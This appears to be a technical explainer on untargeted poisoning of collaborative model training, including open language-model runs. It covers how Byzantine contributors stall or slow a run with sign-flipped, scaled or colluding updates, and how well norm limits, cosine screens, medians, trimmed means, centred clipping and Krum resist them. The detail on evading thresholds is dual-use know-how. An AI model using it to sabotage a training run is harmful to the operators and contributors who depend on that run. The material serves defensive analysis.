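# Attacks that stall or wreck collaborative model training, and how far defences limit them

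## How a shared training run works and how a contributor can spoil it

In collaborative training, many parties each do a share of the computation and merge their results into one machine-learning model. The parties may be university groups, companies, or strangers with spare graphics cards. The idea descends from volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home, which spread scientific calculations over home computers, and it now works at considerable scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that unvetted contributors trained over ordinary internet links.

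Open training runs are vulnerable because any one participant can jeopardise the entire run by sending incorrect updates, deliberately or by mistake, as *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) pointed out. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, through malice or fault, and may collude with others. Some attackers want to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, known as a backdoor. Others mount untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model learn slowly, badly or not at all.

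### One step of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training consists of many small corrections that lower it. For each correction the computer works out the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. It then moves all the parameters the other way:

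xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ·gₜ

Here xₜ stands for the parameters at step t, gₜ for the gradient and γ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the learning rate is too high, updates overshoot and the loss can rise, while a rate that is too low wastes compute. Most large runs change the rate during training. In the Covenant-72B run, it rose to a peak of 0.00012 over the first 1,500 steps and later fell to a tenth of that.

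Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a small random sample, called a batch. This is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent. The resulting estimate is right on average but scattered around the true value, and this scatter is called the gradient noise, σ. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, noted that averaging over a batch divides σ by the square root of the batch size. Averaging over contributors works the same way, so the benefit of pooling is that four times as many honest contributors halve the noise. The noise also makes an attacker's gradient harder to spot, since two honest contributors never send the same gradient.

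Most training software adds momentum, which means it steps along a running average of recent gradients, mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1−β)·gₜ, with β often around 0.9. Random errors largely cancel in this average, but a small push in the same direction at every step does not. A single enormous bad gradient also affects later steps. With β at 0.9, it keeps about 35% of its initial weight ten steps later.

### How the contributions come together

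In the simplest arrangement, data-parallel training, every contributor holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on a different batch. The gradients then have to be averaged. A central machine, the parameter server, can collect them, take the mean, update the model and send it back. But this sends a lot of traffic to one machine. With 100 contributors and a billion parameters, the server receives 100 billion numbers per round.

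All-reduce works without the server. In Butterfly All-Reduce, the variant that Gorbunov and colleagues used, each contributor receives everyone's values for one slice of the parameter list, averages them and returns the result. Each contributor's traffic stays roughly proportional to the size of the model, however many others join. But there is no longer a trusted machine to run a filter, and a contributor can now return a false average for its slice as well as send a false gradient.

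Even this requires too much communication for home internet connections if it happens at every step, so open runs often exchange pseudo-gradients instead. A contributor trains alone for a while, subtracts the new parameters from the ones it started with, and sends the difference, which the others average as if it were a gradient. Covenant-72B's contributors took 30 local steps per exchange and compressed each pseudo-gradient more than 146-fold. Defenders therefore have fewer messages to inspect, but each message can affect the model more.

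Some models do not fit on one contributor's hardware. Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of layers, called stages, and assigns them to different contributors. Each contributor passes its intermediate results (activations) to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) explained in *SENTINEL* that this changes the security problem, because the traffic between stages goes straight into another contributor's computation without being averaged, so a better averaging rule cannot protect it. An error introduced early can also grow from layer to layer and cross an alarm threshold only several stages later, so that the alarm flags an honest worker.

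### Why one bad contributor controls a plain average

Suppose n contributors take part in a round, and the honest ones' updates add up to S. One attacker wants the average to come out as some chosen value U. The attacker sends nU − S, and the average is

(S + nU − S) / n = U.

U can take any value. Blanchard and colleagues proved the same for every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero, so giving some contributors less weight than others doesn't stop the attacker, who can compensate by sending a larger number.

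For example, in a run with five workers and a single parameter, four honest workers might send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2 and average 1.05. The fifth can do any of the following.

| Average the attacker wants | Value the attacker sends | Effect on this parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.7 | moves the right way at about half speed |
| 0 | −4.2 | stays where it is |
| −1 | −9.2 | moves the wrong way |
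| −1,000 | −5,004.2 | lands far from any sensible value |

A real update has millions or billions of entries, and the same arithmetic applies to each. An attacker needs to know what the other workers sent to hit a target exactly, but not to wreck the model. A worker who sends −10,000 without knowing the other values still drags the average to about −2,000.

Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, the trimmed mean or clipping, limit the attacker's otherwise unlimited influence. How much influence remains depends on what one assumes about the attacker.

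### What the defender has to assume

Researchers call these assumptions the threat model. The most basic is the attacker share δ, the fraction of contributors in a round who are Byzantine. Gorbunov and colleagues allowed any share below one half. Once the share reaches one half, no rule that treats all contributors alike can separate the honest ones from the attackers.

Researchers dispute how large δ is in practice. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied federated learning, in which phones or institutions train a common model on data they keep to themselves. They criticised papers on untargeted attacks for assuming attacker shares of 20 to 50%. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million hijacked phones. They put the realistic ceiling at 0.1% for attackers who can only tamper with a phone's data and 0.01%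 for those who can rewrite the model updates it sends. At such shares, even the plain average was fairly robust in their tests, though an attacker share of 0.01% cut accuracy on one image benchmark from 83.4% to 73.4%.

Those percentages apply to huge fleets of phones from which the server draws a few dozen per round, so most rounds contain no attacker. Open language-model runs are much smaller. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, 1.2-billion-parameter run that averaged updates from the 15 best-scoring contributors in each round. One attacker among them would have been nearly 7% of the round. In a pipeline, the share that matters is the attackers' share of each stage. If 100 workers form ten stages of ten, six attackers are 6% of the run, but they are a majority of one stage if they are all placed in it.

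Whether attackers collude is a separate assumption from how many there are, and it can matter more. Blanchard and colleagues considered a server that selects the update closest to all the others. This rule withstands one attacker but fails against two who collude, because one can send a far-off value that pulls the group's centre away from the honest updates while the other submits exactly that centre. Dolatabadi and colleagues first assumed that attackers do not collude, then relaxed this assumption. A defence tested only under the first assumption has faced a weaker threat.

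An attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that attackers could see every honest update. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do with less. If everyone samples from the same data, colluders can compute honest updates on their own machines and use them to estimate how everyone else's are distributed. In open runs, attackers may be able to see every update anyway. Contributors to the 1.2-billion-parameter run posted their pseudo-gradients where all the others could read them, and Lidin and colleagues (2025) worried about participants who copy one and submit it before the round closes. An attacker with time to do that also has time to compute a harmful update based on what the others posted.

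The defender must also decide whether to assume that the attackers stay the same throughout the run. Gorbunov and colleagues assumed a fixed set of attackers. A defence that builds trust over time must allow for contributors who behave well for a month and then attack, or whose machines start to fail. SETI@home, which searched for extraterrestrial radio signals on volunteers' computers, faced a mild form of this problem. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the project gradually exempted computers from double-checking after several verified results in a row, but still checked them occasionally.

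Fake identities undermine all of the above, since δ counts accounts, not people. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party registers many accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator has already dealt with this, which is reasonable for a phone maker but much less reasonable for a run that anyone may join. Hardware costs help only partly. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so an honest identity was expensive, but an identity that posts copied or invented numbers doesn't need that hardware and has to be caught some other way. An open run therefore needs admission rules that produce an honest majority, because the defender cannot assume one.

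### Divergence, stalls and slowdown

From most to least harmful, an attack can make a run diverge, stall or slow down. A run diverges when its loss rises and does not recover, or when its parameters become useless, for instance because they turn into "not a number" values that spread through every later calculation. It stalls when the loss levels off above what the same model could have reached. It slows down when it reaches that lower loss but needs more steps or more compute.

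Slowdown is the extra training an attacked run needs to reach the same loss as a clean run. If the clean run reaches a loss of 2.50 after 100,000 steps and the attacked run after 130,000, the slowdown is 30%. Compute is a fairer unit than steps when the defence itself uses up compute, for example by discarding honest updates or redoing other contributors' work. Residual slowdown is the slowdown an attacker can still cause with a given defence running. For a stall, the natural measure is the final loss gap, which is the difference in loss between the attacked and clean runs after the same number of steps.

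Both measures require comparison with a clean run, and clean runs vary. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected hardware faults into the training of small language models. They first trained a fault-free 60-million-parameter model from ten different random starting points and got a loss of 4.30, give or take 0.006. They could not have distinguished a smaller difference from normal variation. The timing of the measurement also matters. *TrainSDC* (2026), another fault-injection study, recorded both the largest change in loss and the change still present at the end of training. Faults in some parts of the model produced large jumps that faded, while faults in the part that computes attention queries and keys left more lasting damage. The size of a jump in loss is therefore a poor guide to how many training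 steps an attack has wasted.

Stalls and slowdowns also overlap because of the learning-rate schedule. If the rate shrinks towards the end of a fixed budget of steps, a run that has fallen behind cannot catch up, and the slowdown leaves it with a higher final loss. The operator can close part of that gap by extending the schedule. Covenant-72B's operators held the rate flat for 13,500 steps when fewer contributors joined than they had planned for, and a slowed run would need the same remedy.

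### Three places an attack can show

Visibility is how readily an attack shows, and a defender can look in three places.

The first level is the single update. The −5,004.2 in the table is obvious beside four values near 1, and accidental faults can be just as obvious. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the overall size of the gradient normally stayed around 2, but certain faults pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. A harmful update that falls within the range of honest ones can't be detected at this level.

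An attack that looks normal in any one round may still show up in the contributor's history. Suppose someone shifts a parameter by σ/2 in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, the noise in the average of this contributor's deviations from the group falls to σ/10 if the rounds are independent, so the steady shift is five times the noise. This kind of detection takes time, during which the attack continues to affect the model, and it fails if the attacker changes accounts.

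The last signal is the loss curve. It registers harm from any source but does not identify the source, so it is both the broadest signal and the least specific. Small spikes are part of normal training, and Altenbernd and colleagues could not tell them apart from the spikes caused by the faults they introduced. Plateaus are also ambiguous. Late in the Covenant-72B run, the loss began to level off, and the operators got it moving again by lowering the rate at which they applied the combined updates. A plateau caused by an attacker might have looked much the same.

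A normal-looking loss curve is only partial evidence that training is sound. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent and recurring hardware faults, found many cases in which the loss seemed well behaved although the computation was corrupt. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) followed training on real faulty machines and found that the parameters drifted away from the correct ones while the pretraining loss stayed similar. This drift doesn't by itself add training steps, so these cases are less alarming than they sound for someone who cares only about slowdown. On some of the same machines, however, later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) produced loss spikes, and a few of those ruined the model.

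The most damaging attacks are generally also the easiest to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their monitor against more than 75 attack set-ups, and it was far more reliable at catching the attacks that raised the loss most than at catching weak ones. The worrying exceptions are attacks that slow training considerably but are hard to detect.

### Who would bother

Baruch and colleagues called preventing convergence "not very interesting" because the attacker gains no later benefit, and the server detects that something is wrong and can respond. For example, it can block groups of workers in turn and check the results. They preferred backdoors, which give the attacker something to use afterwards.

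Both halves of the argument assume that the attack is blatant. Shejwalkar and colleagues described a competitor who wants a rival's model to be slightly worse. If the model could have reached 85% accuracy but ends up between 78 and 82%, the competitor gains an edge and the rival can't tell, because it never knew 85% was possible. A loss curve is similarly hard to judge when no one has trained the model before. The motive may be thin, and Shejwalkar and colleagues doubted that the attack would be profitable at scale on phones, since a team able to control that many devices could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. That objection is much weaker for an open run with a few dozen contributors, where the attack costs far less.

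Other saboteurs seek no benefit for themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern who it alleged had "maliciously interfered" with model training. The company later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It alleged that the intern had tampered with the project in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). This case involved an insider altering code rather than a volunteer sending bad updates, and ByteDance maintained that its official projects had not suffered. But if the allegation is true, a grudge was enough to motivate sabotage. Such a saboteur also has no need to be subtle. Lidin and colleagues (2025) listed among their system's remaining risks a single oversized update that arrives before the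 contributor's score has had time to fall.

In a run that pays its contributors, the most likely cheat wants the money and does not care about the model. *SETI@home* records that volunteers hacked the software to get credit for work they had not done, even though the credit brought them only standing. When tokens are at stake, contributors may copy one another or register several times. *DICE* (2026), which designs a paid scheme for adapting existing models, treats such free-riding separately from poisoning because free-riding may barely affect the model's performance. It still wastes money, though. If five of fifteen contributors each copy a different honest one, the run pays fifteen people for an average as noisy as one from nine independent contributors. Lidin and colleagues (2025) noted that contributors can also send faulty updates in good faith, while trying out changes that they hope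 will earn more.

Some damage is accidental. The published version of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and lopsided local data as causes of failure alongside deliberate attack. Silent hardware errors occur even in professionally run data centres. Altenbernd and colleagues cite Google's report that such errors disrupted its Gemini training every week or two, and Meta's count of six incidents in 54 days. Volunteers' machines, some of them overclocked and overheating, are unlikely to be more reliable. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that, for detection, a deliberate untargeted attack and an arbitrary system failure look alike. A long run will therefore probably receive bad updates even if nobody attacks it, and the defender's first job is to stop the crude ones.

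## Screening out oversized and sign-flipped updates

The crudest deliberate attack multiplies a gradient by a negative number, −λ. With λ = 1 the attacker sends the exact reverse of a proper update, and with λ = 1,000 the reversed update is also 1,000 times as large. Papers use the term "sign flipping" for different values of λ. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) uses it for λ = 1, *RSA* (2018) for λ = 4, and *Zeno++* (2019) for λ = 10. A claim that a defence withstands sign flipping therefore means little unless λ is given. Here sign flipping means λ = 1, and an attack with a much larger λ is called a scaling attack.

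### What the attack does to a plain average

Suppose a share δ of contributors sends −λg, where g is the true gradient, and the honest contributors send g on average. The plain average is then

(1 − δ)g − λδg = (1 − δ − λδ)g.

The factor in front of g is how much of the signal remains. Training stalls when this factor reaches zero, at λ = (1 − δ)/δ, and for larger λ the model moves in the direction that increases the loss. With δ = 0.1, λ must exceed 9 to reverse the average.

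An image classification experiment in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) fits this. Four of ten workers sent −5 times their gradient, and the defence did not detect them. The formula gives 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the loss should rise faster than it normally falls. When the attack came early in training, the parameters became "not a number" values within one epoch (one pass through the training data). When it came after the learning rate had dropped a hundredfold, late in training, accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40%.

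When a fraction δ of contributors use plain sign flipping, the average update keeps 1 − 2δ of its signal. This stays positive as long as honest contributors are in the majority, so flippers cannot reverse a plain average, but they can slow training a great deal. At δ = 0.25 the signal halves, and if the learning rate stays fixed and the steps are small, the run needs roughly twice as many steps.

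Doubling the learning rate looks like an easy remedy. It restores the signal, but it also doubles the noise. The cost follows from a standard bound on the change in loss over one step, which *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) sets out for ordinary training. With the weakened signal put in, it becomes

expected change ≤ −γ(1 − 2δ)‖g‖² + ½γ²L[(1 − 2δ)²‖g‖² + V].

Here γ is the learning rate, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, L limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves, and V is the variance of the noise in the average. The attack does not change V, because a flipped gradient is as noisy as an unflipped one. When V is much larger than ‖g‖², the best learning rate is proportional to 1 − 2δ and the best progress per step is proportional to (1 − 2δ)². The number of samples needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2δ)², so training needs four times as many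 samples at δ = 0.25.

The double and fourfold figures are compatible because they assume different learning rates. At the old rate, the loss falls half as fast, but it also levels off at a higher value, where the noise cancels each step's smaller gain. To get the loss as low as in the clean run, the operator has to halve the learning rate, so each step makes a quarter of the progress because both the signal and the rate are halved.

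| Attacker share δ | λ at which the average reverses | Signal left by sign flipping | Steps at a fixed learning rate | Steps when noise dominates | The same, with flippers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.9 | × 1.11 | × 1.23 | × 1.05 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.8 | × 1.25 | × 1.56 | × 1.11 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 | × 1.33 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.2 | × 5 | × 25 | × 1.67 |

These figures are derived by assuming a plain average, contributors who all sample from the same data, attackers who negate their own gradients and, in the last two columns, a suitably retuned learning rate. The baseline is a run in which every contributor is honest. Under these assumptions, sixteen contributors, including four who flip signs, learn no faster than four honest ones. Removing the four attackers restores the speed of twelve honest ones.

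The accuracy lost to sign-flipping varies with the task. In tests by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, with four of ten workers sending sign-flipped gradients, plain averaging reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, against 91.7% using honest gradients alone. On the harder hundred-class version it reached 38.3% against 68.0%. These gaps were measured after a fixed training budget, so they cannot confirm the 25-fold figure, but they show that an attack too weak to reverse the average can still make the trained model much less accurate.

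### Why rescaling optimisers do not undo it

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If every gradient shrinks by half, the division cancels the change. Adam would therefore repair a sign-flipping attack only if the gradients had no noise.

*MoLS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the size of Adam's average step for one parameter as |μ|/√(μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean gradient and σ is its noise, here the noise left in the combined update. Sign flipping at δ = 0.25 halves μ and leaves σ unchanged. The step shrinks only from 0.995 to 0.981 if μ starts at ten times σ, but it falls by about half, from 0.0995 to 0.0499, if μ starts at a tenth of σ.

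Which case applies depends on the training run. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tracked the signal-to-noise ratio of every parameter in an image classifier trained on batches of 128. By about the fortieth epoch, all the ratios had fallen below 1.15, and they stayed there. But *AdamS* (2025) points out that the mean can far exceed the noise at the very large batch sizes used for the largest language models. To know how much protection Adam gives, an operator has to measure the ratio on honest updates repeatedly during training.

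Keeping only the sign of each number is a more drastic kind of rescaling. In Bernstein and colleagues' scheme, each worker sends plus or minus for every parameter and the majority decides, so λ has no effect, but reversing the direction still does. They prove a bound with a noise term proportional to 1/((1 − 2δ)√M), where M is the number of workers. At δ = 0.25, keeping that term the same size as at δ = 0 takes four times as many workers, the same factor as before.

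Their guarantee holds for any attacker share below one half, but only against attackers who choose how to distort a gradient before seeing it. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) considers attackers who know the true sign and always vote against it. The vote then withstands them only if their share is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that an honest worker gets the sign right. This limit is 44% when p is 0.9 and 9% when p is 0.55.

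### A limit on length

An update's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is quick to compute and exposes scaling attacks immediately. When Gorbunov and colleagues tested flipped gradients amplified a thousandfold, they deliberately left out a norm check because it would have caught the attackers "right away" and they wanted to test clipping.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes SignGuard, a filter that discards any update whose norm is less than 0.1 times or more than 3 times the median norm of all updates. An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest norms, whatever the attackers send. The lower limit is loose because short updates do little harm.

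The check has to run before averaging. Suppose one of 15 contributors sends −1,000 times the true gradient (λ = 1,000). The average becomes (14 − 1,000)/15, or about −66 times the true gradient, and a single step moves the model far from where it was. Lowering the sender's score afterwards does not undo that step. The code should also accept an update only if its norm is below the limit. If it instead rejects updates whose norm is above the limit, it will let through an invalid update whose norm is "not a number" (NaN), because every such comparison with NaN is false in standard floating-point arithmetic.

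To set the upper limit, the operator can run trusted machines at several stages of training, record each update's norm divided by the round's median, and place the limit just above the largest ratio observed. A ratio is better than a fixed length because gradients change size during training. An upper limit set too low rejects honest updates, and if it excludes 1% of them, a run with 15 contributors loses one about every seven rounds. The lower limit should be low enough to accept contributors who process much more data than the others, since they are among the most useful in the run. Where noise dominates the gradient, a batch sixteen times as large gives a gradient about a quarter as long.

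An attacker who knows the limit can send an update just inside it. If the limit is R times the median norm, attackers can cancel the honest signal when they make up just 1/(1 + R) of participants, which is 25% for R = 3. Xu and colleagues tried this with 20% attackers, which by the same calculation leaves a fifth of the honest signal. With the norm limit as the only defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 44%, compared with 93% without attackers.

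### Giving every update the same length

Normalisation divides each update by its own norm, so −g and −1,000g come out identical and an attacker gains nothing by scaling an update up. Lidin and colleagues (2025) normalised updates this way in their open 1.2-billion-parameter run. They expected valid updates to differ little in length, since everyone trained on random samples of the same data, and in simulations with only honest contributors, normalising did not affect convergence. The Covenant-72B run used a related rule based on the median norm. Normalisation needs no threshold, but runs with only honest contributors are still useful for checking that it does no harm.

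The order of operations matters here as well. Lidin and colleagues also reduced the combined update to its signs, which fixes the size of the final step, but one contributor could still have determined those signs by sending a huge update. Bolatov and colleagues likewise rescale the combined update to a fixed length but still need a robust averaging rule to protect its direction. If the contributors hold different data, the proof by Bolatov and colleagues allows for an error that further training does not remove.

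After normalisation, a scaling attack is no worse than sign flipping. One attacker among 15 leaves 13/15 of the signal, so the run needs about 15% more steps at a fixed learning rate, or 33% more where noise dominates. Excluding the attacker would reduce the 33% to 7%, but the update's length is no longer a reason to exclude it.

### Comparing directions

Defences can also check an update's direction, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Xu and colleagues suggest using either the median of an update's similarities to all the others or its similarity to the previous round's combined update. FLTrust, which *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) adapts, compares each update with a reference gradient and also normalises its length.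 The method in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) scores updates by their alignment with a reference gradient and subtracts a penalty for length.

However, honest updates may hardly point in the same direction. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that participants' updates were almost at right angles to one another. Each update consists mostly of its own noise, with only a small part shared with the others.

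For example, suppose one of ten contributors flips the signs of its updates. The true gradient has length 1, and each contributor's noise has length 10, spread evenly over 1,000 independent directions. The screen rejects every update with a negative cosine.

| Compared with | Average cosine, honest update | Average cosine, flipped update | Honest updates rejected | Flipped updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
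| one other honest update | 0.010 | −0.010 | 38% | 38% |
| the mean of all ten | 0.33 | 0.28 | almost none | almost all |
| the mean of the other nine | 0.023 | −0.029 | 24% | 18% |

In the second row the check fails completely, because the flipped update makes up a tenth of the mean and so resembles it. Leaving each update out of the mean it is compared with fixes this, but the check still rejects a quarter of honest updates. If the operator lowers the threshold until the check rejects only 1% of honest updates, it accepts about 75% of flipped ones. Using the previous round's combined update as the reference also avoids comparing an update with itself, but that reference includes whatever the attackers contributed to it.

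The check can work even when honest updates are nearly at right angles to the reference, as long as their average cosine is larger than its random scatter, which is about 0.03 in the example. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* gives a variance equivalent to a scatter of only 0.0006, so a cosine of 0.01 would stand out clearly. To find out which situation applies, the operator can collect honest updates and compute their cosines with the chosen reference, then negate each update and compute the cosines again to see what sign-flipped updates would look like. If the two sets of cosines overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them within a single round.

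Xu and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off for SignGuard, which sorts updates into groups by their proportions of positive, negative and zero entries and keeps the largest group. In their CIFAR-10 model, positive and negative entries were nearly balanced, so flipping them barely changed these proportions, and 39% of flipped updates got through. Adding cosine similarity cut this to 10%, but the filter discarded 24% of honest updates. Direction and length checks work much better together than apart. Against scaled-up flips, grouping alone gave 25% accuracy because it didn't limit the size of the updates it let through. Combining it with the norm limit gave 92%.

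When one round holds too little information, the screen can combine several. In the example, averaging each contributor's cosine with the other nine over 16 independent rounds cuts the scatter to a quarter. A threshold at zero then rejects about 0.2% of honest contributors and catches practically every flipper. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' defence, SafeguardSGD, applies the same principle to gradients. It keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients and finds the worker whose sum lies closest to those of a majority. It treats the distance from that sum needed to include the majority as the normal spread, and removes any worker whose sum is more than 1.5 times that distance away. A flipper's consistent bias soon exceeds the random variation among honest sums. SafeguardSGD removed all four sign flippers within 150 steps, and final accuracy matched that of a run without them.

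The defence removed nobody when the attackers sent −0.6 times their gradient, because their sums stayed inside the threshold. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Colluders can stay within such limits in other ways if they build their updates from the mean of the honest updates instead of negating their own gradients.

A change of account also resets the running sum, so a sign-flipping attacker can gain up to 150 more steps with each new account. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) assumes the worst case, in which a different random set of devices misbehaves in every round and the server cannot accumulate evidence against any device.

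## Combining updates by median, trimmed mean or clipping

If the attackers change from round to round, the operator has no history to judge them by and can only limit each participant's influence within a single round. Robust aggregation rules do this without identifying the attackers.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The server collects the n values that contributors sent for parameter k and sorts them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one:

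g[k] = median(x₁[k], x₂[k], …, xₙ[k])

The trimmed mean drops the b smallest and the b largest values and averages the rest:

g[k] = (sum of the n − 2b remaining values) / (n − 2b)

Suppose four honest workers again send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter, and an attacker sends −10,000. The plain average is about −1,999. The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean with b = 1, which drops −10,000 and 1.2. Both results are 0.05 below the honest average of 1.05, and the attacker gains nothing by sending −10 million instead.

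As long as attackers are in the minority, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The trimmed mean, which drops the b highest and b lowest values, is guaranteed to lie in that range only if b is at least the number of attackers. If two of five workers send −10,000 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 0.9, but the trimmed mean with b = 1 is about −3,333. The operator therefore has to guess an upper limit on the number of attackers before using the trimmed mean.

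The median and the trimmed mean differ little in very small groups. With four contributors and b = 1, the trimmed mean averages the two middle values, which is the usual definition of the median for an even count. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that, in groups of four, half of the robust rules it tested failed once two contributors attacked.

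The median of an even number of values is usually defined as the average of the middle two, but some implementations take the lower one. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) uses the value at position n/2, rounded up, which is the eighth of 16, and PyTorch's standard median function also returns the lower middle value. If 16 honest values follow a bell curve with spread σ, this biases every parameter's gradient downward by about 0.08σ at every step, even without an attack. Averaging the middle two values avoids this bias.

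### Centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a rule that treats each update as a whole. Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and measures how far each update lies from it. It shortens any deviation longer than a radius τ to length τ, keeping its direction, and then adds the average deviation to v:

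new v = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server can repeat this with the new v. In the five-worker example, suppose the previous result was 0.8 and τ is 0.5. The honest deviations, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, stay as they are, and the attacker's −10,000.8 becomes −0.5. The average deviation is 0.1, so one pass gives 0.9, and further passes settle at 0.925. Other radii give very different results:

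| τ | Result after one pass from 0.8 | Result after many passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.806 | 1.0 (the median) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −1.45 |
| 1,000 | −199 | −249 |
| 20,000 | −1,999 | −1,999 (the plain average) |

The passes settle where the shortened deviations cancel out. If τ is smaller than nearly every deviation, clipping shortens nearly all of them to the same length, so only their directions matter. The result is then close to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates (for a single parameter, the ordinary median). If τ is larger than every deviation, none are shortened and the result is the average.

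Karimireddy and colleagues proved their guarantee for attacker shares up to 10%. It allows an error of up to 4,000 times the attacker share times the honest updates' squared spread, though they did not try to make the constant small. Their experiments used much larger attacker shares, with 5 or 11 attackers among 25 workers. The formula also suggests a higher limit. If v drifted far from the honest updates, each honest contributor would pull it back by τ and each attacker could push it away by at most τ, so a minority of attackers couldn't drive it away indefinitely.

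Researchers disagree on how many passes to run. Karimireddy and colleagues used one by default, after getting similar accuracy with one, three and five. Gorbunov and colleagues found that stopping early could significantly reduce the quality of the final model, and ran passes until the result settled. One pass moves v by at most τ, so it should be enough when the gradient changes little between rounds, but not when τ is small and the starting point is far off. In the table, a τ of 0.01 needs more than 50 passes.

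### Choosing the clipping radius

Gorbunov and colleagues chose two clipping radii based on the variation they measured in normal training. A radius of 10 clipped almost no vectors, and a radius of 1 clipped almost half. These radii are specific to their model, but an operator training a different model can aim for the same proportions by running trusted machines, recording how far each update lies from the previous round's result, and setting the radius τ at the chosen percentile of those distances.

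The choice of percentile depends on the attack. With 7 attackers among 16 peers, Gorbunov and colleagues found that the larger radius was most vulnerable to huge updates and the smaller one to small coordinated shifts. They preferred the smaller radius, combined with checks that recompute some of the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues reported stable accuracy at radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but most of their attacks used updates of roughly normal size, so those tests are weak evidence about the danger of a large radius.

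A suitable radius also changes during training as the gradient noise changes. If the noise is spread evenly over many parameters, honest updates all lie at nearly the same distance from the reference, and a small change in the radius τ can take the share of updates clipped from almost none to almost all, so the operator should log that share throughout the run. *ByzFL*, an open-source Python library by González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), includes an adaptive method that sets a clipping limit from the updates.

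If contributors send momentum instead of raw gradients, the operator needs a smaller clipping radius, τ. Karimireddy and colleagues multiplied τ by 1 − β, which reduces it from 10 to 1 when β is 0.9. But momentum with β = 0.9 reduces independent noise only to about 23% of its original size, so their adjustment clips a larger share of honest updates. Measuring the distances again with momentum is safer.

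### Krum, Bulyan and the single-parameter attack

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which returns one of the n submitted updates unchanged. If the operator expects at most f attackers, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. It leaves out the more distant updates to resist colluders, who can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others.

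With five workers and f = 1, Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 both score 0.05, and the attacker's −10,000 scores about 200 million. Krum returns the value with the lowest score, which here is either 1.0 or 1.1.

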